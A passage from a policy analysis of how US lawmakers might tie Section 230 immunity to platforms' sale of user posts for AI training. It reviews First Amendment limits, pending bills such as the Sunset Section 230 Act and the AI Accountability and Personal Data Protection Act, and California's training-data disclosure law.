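The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies such as Google a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's articles, though anyone may copy the text for free. If paid access counted as a sale, the foundation could lose its Section 230 protection from lawsuits by people who object to what volunteers have written about them. Most of its money comes from donations, so it would probably stop selling the feed.

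Stack Overflow might choose the sale instead. Answers about programming rarely accuse anyone of anything, so the shield is worth less to Stack Overflow than to Reddit. Stack Overflow also has a much smaller advertising business, which makes its licensing income harder to replace. A rule that forced this choice would therefore be most effective against platforms where people write about one another, which is some argument for it.

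A small forum has no archive an AI developer would pay for, so the rule wouldn't affect it directly. But its hosting company might sell the posts it hosts, as Automattic prepared to do. Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, so a blogger on WordPress.com has her own shield against claims over her readers' comments. Congress would need to make clear that she keeps that shield if Automattic sells the comments.

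### First Amendment limits

Congress could repeal Section 230 outright without violating the First Amendment, but a law that withdrew the shield only from platforms that sell posts would be easier to challenge.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. The Court treated the sale of information as speech and objected that the law singled out one use and one group of speakers. A platform would argue that supplying posts to AI developers is speech too, and that Congress can't make it give up that speech to keep an unrelated legal protection.

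The government would reply that it was only setting the limits of a benefit and that platforms remained free to sell. That is a good answer if selling removes a platform's immunity only for claims about the sale, because the benefit and the condition then concern the same activity. It is weaker if selling exposes the platform to lawsuits over everything it hosts, since most of those lawsuits would be unrelated to AI training. Courts don't appear to have ruled on either kind of condition.

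### What Congress has proposed

Two older bills, neither of which passed, came closer to forcing this choice than anything now before Congress. In 2020 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed removing Section 230 protection from large platforms that showed advertising based on people's behaviour or supplied data for it. The SAFE TECH Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have removed protection where a platform "accepted payment to make the speech available". Warner was concerned with paid advertising, but those words fit a data licensing deal quite well, so the bill could have exposed platforms to claims over posts they sold.

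The table covers more recent proposals and California's disclosure law as of December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal or law | Status | Would it affect the sale of posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset Section 230 Act | In committee | Only by removing the shield from all platforms, whether or not they sell |
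| Representative Hageman's House repeal bill | In committee | Same |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Blocked in 2023 and lapsed | Hardly, but it would expose AI developers and platforms' own AI tools |
| Deepfake Liability Act | Introduced in December 2025 | No |
| Child exploitation measure in the Senate's defence bill | Pending in November 2026 | No |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | In committee | Yes, by requiring separate consent |
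| California's training-data disclosure law | In force since January 2026 | Yes, by making developers disclose whether they bought or licensed data |

The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Five Republicans and five Democrats sponsored it, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin. Platforms would lose the shield whether or not they sold users' posts, so the bill gives them no reason to end data licensing deals.

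The bill would also remove a rule that US courts can enforce a foreign defamation judgment against a platform only if it is consistent with Section 230. A builder who won such a judgment would then face one fewer obstacle to enforcing it in the US, though it would still have to meet First Amendment standards.

Graham complained that platforms earn billions from advertising while nobody can sue them, according to his office's *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025). This is the fairness argument against the shield, applied to advertising, the larger of Reddit's two sources of income. Durbin wants people harmed online to be able to sue companies, according to his office's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025).

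Experts who spoke to The Washington Times (2026) warned that platforms might respond by removing too much or by giving up moderation entirely. Both fears are reasonable, because repeal could make moderation a legal risk again, as it was before 1996. Platforms that removed too much would delete Ana's mostly accurate warning early on, since deleting it costs much less than investigating a deposit.

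The bill had not moved beyond the Senate commerce committee by mid-2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*. California Insider reported that Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would end Section 230 at the end of December 2026. Congress is now almost certain to miss that deadline.

Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2023. It would have removed the shield from claims involving "the use or provision of generative AI", according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. The builder could have sued the developer over a chatbot's answer, or the platform over an AI summary, without having to overcome a Section 230 defense. Supplying posts to a developer is not using or providing generative AI in the ordinary sense, so the sale would probably have kept whatever protection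 it has.

In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz objected, Techdirt reported in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*. Opponents included the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, which seldom agree. Their joint letter, which Techdirt quoted in *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill*, warned of harm to free expression and content moderation. The bill's wording gave them reason for concern, because a claim over a post that a user wrote with a chatbot also involves the use of generative AI.

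The Deepfake Liability Act, a bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Jake Auchincloss, would make Section 230 immunity conditional. A platform would keep the shield only if it took basic steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, investigated credible complaints and removed intimate or privacy-violating content that victims identified (Deseret News, 2025). Because the condition concerns harm to the victim, a court could check compliance by looking at how the platform handled her complaint, without seeing its financial records.

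Congress may act sooner on child exploitation. A measure from Hawley and Durbin would let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. Durbin, who retires in January, urged his colleagues to finish it before then.

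### The consent bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would affect the sale of posts far more than repealing Section 230 would, though it doesn't mention that section. It would let people sue anyone who sells their data, or trains generative AI on it, without their "express, prior consent". The data it covers includes any information linked to a specific person and any copyrighted work a person created, registered or not.

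Reddit's user agreement would not count as consent. The platform would have to name each buyer in a notice separate from its terms and make sure the user saw it. Consent would also be invalid if the platform demanded it in return for an account, unless the sale was reasonably necessary to provide the service. Advertising already pays for Reddit, so it would be hard to show that the sale was necessary.

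A successful plaintiff could recover her losses, three times the profit from her data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest, plus her lawyers' fees and possibly punitive damages. The profit on one post is a fraction of a cent, so the $1,000 minimum would matter most. If each of Reddit's 50.7 million logged-in daily users at the end of 2025 won that amount, the company would owe more than $50 billion, over 300 times its yearly licensing income. The bill would also override arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, which would remove the main procedural obstacles to small claims.

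Under the bill, Ana's post would give three people a claim over the sale. Ana wrote the text, the neighbour took the photograph, and the accusation is information about the builder. Section 230 might not block the builder's claim, because under the Fourth Circuit's reading in *Henderson*, a claim about missing consent isn't a claim that something in the post is improper. The platform could ask Ana for permission, but it has no practical way to ask everyone its users have mentioned.

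Because the bill covers training as well as selling, Meta and X couldn't avoid it by building their own models, and scrapers would be liable too. Platforms would probably ask users to opt in, as YouTube does for outside developers, and some would pay users to agree.

Blumenthal argued that people need rights they can enforce themselves instead of relying on the government, according to Hawley's office. *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025), an article by lawyers in The National Law Review, said that the bill would make the fair use defence meaningless for AI developers. That follows from the bill's text, which has no fair use exception.

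The larger problem is that the bill isn't limited to AI companies or to training, and it has no exception for journalism or research. Read literally, the bill might let the builder sue Ana for writing about him without his consent, even if every word were true, which the First Amendment would not allow. A narrower bill that covered only bulk sales and training would avoid most of this problem and still reach Reddit's deals. The Senate judiciary committee had taken no recorded action on the bill by mid-2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*.

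### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

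The law applies to the buyer of an archive, not to the platform that sells it. Ana could learn from a summary that a developer had licensed Reddit posts, which might help her show that a platform had ignored an opt-out. She couldn't learn from it whether her own post was in the dataset or what the developer had paid, and the law gives her no right to refuse.

### What the new Congress has signalled

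Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, they plan bills on data centres' electricity costs, independent testing of AI models and companies' liability when AI systems cause harm. None of the plans it describes covers Section 230 or the sale of posts. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. However, lawmakers could attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

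A liability law could still affect data licensing indirectly. If developers had to pay for their chatbots' false statements, they would have reason to ask platforms for cleaner data, or for a promise to cover losses from false posts. That would put some of the cost of Ana's sentence on the companies that profit from selling it, without changing Section 230.

Congress can also investigate without passing a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies, platforms and privacy among the subjects lawmakers say they will pursue, and the new majority will be able to issue subpoenas. A committee that obtained Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI could find out what the developers may do with posts, whether they must delete them, and who pays if a post is defamatory.
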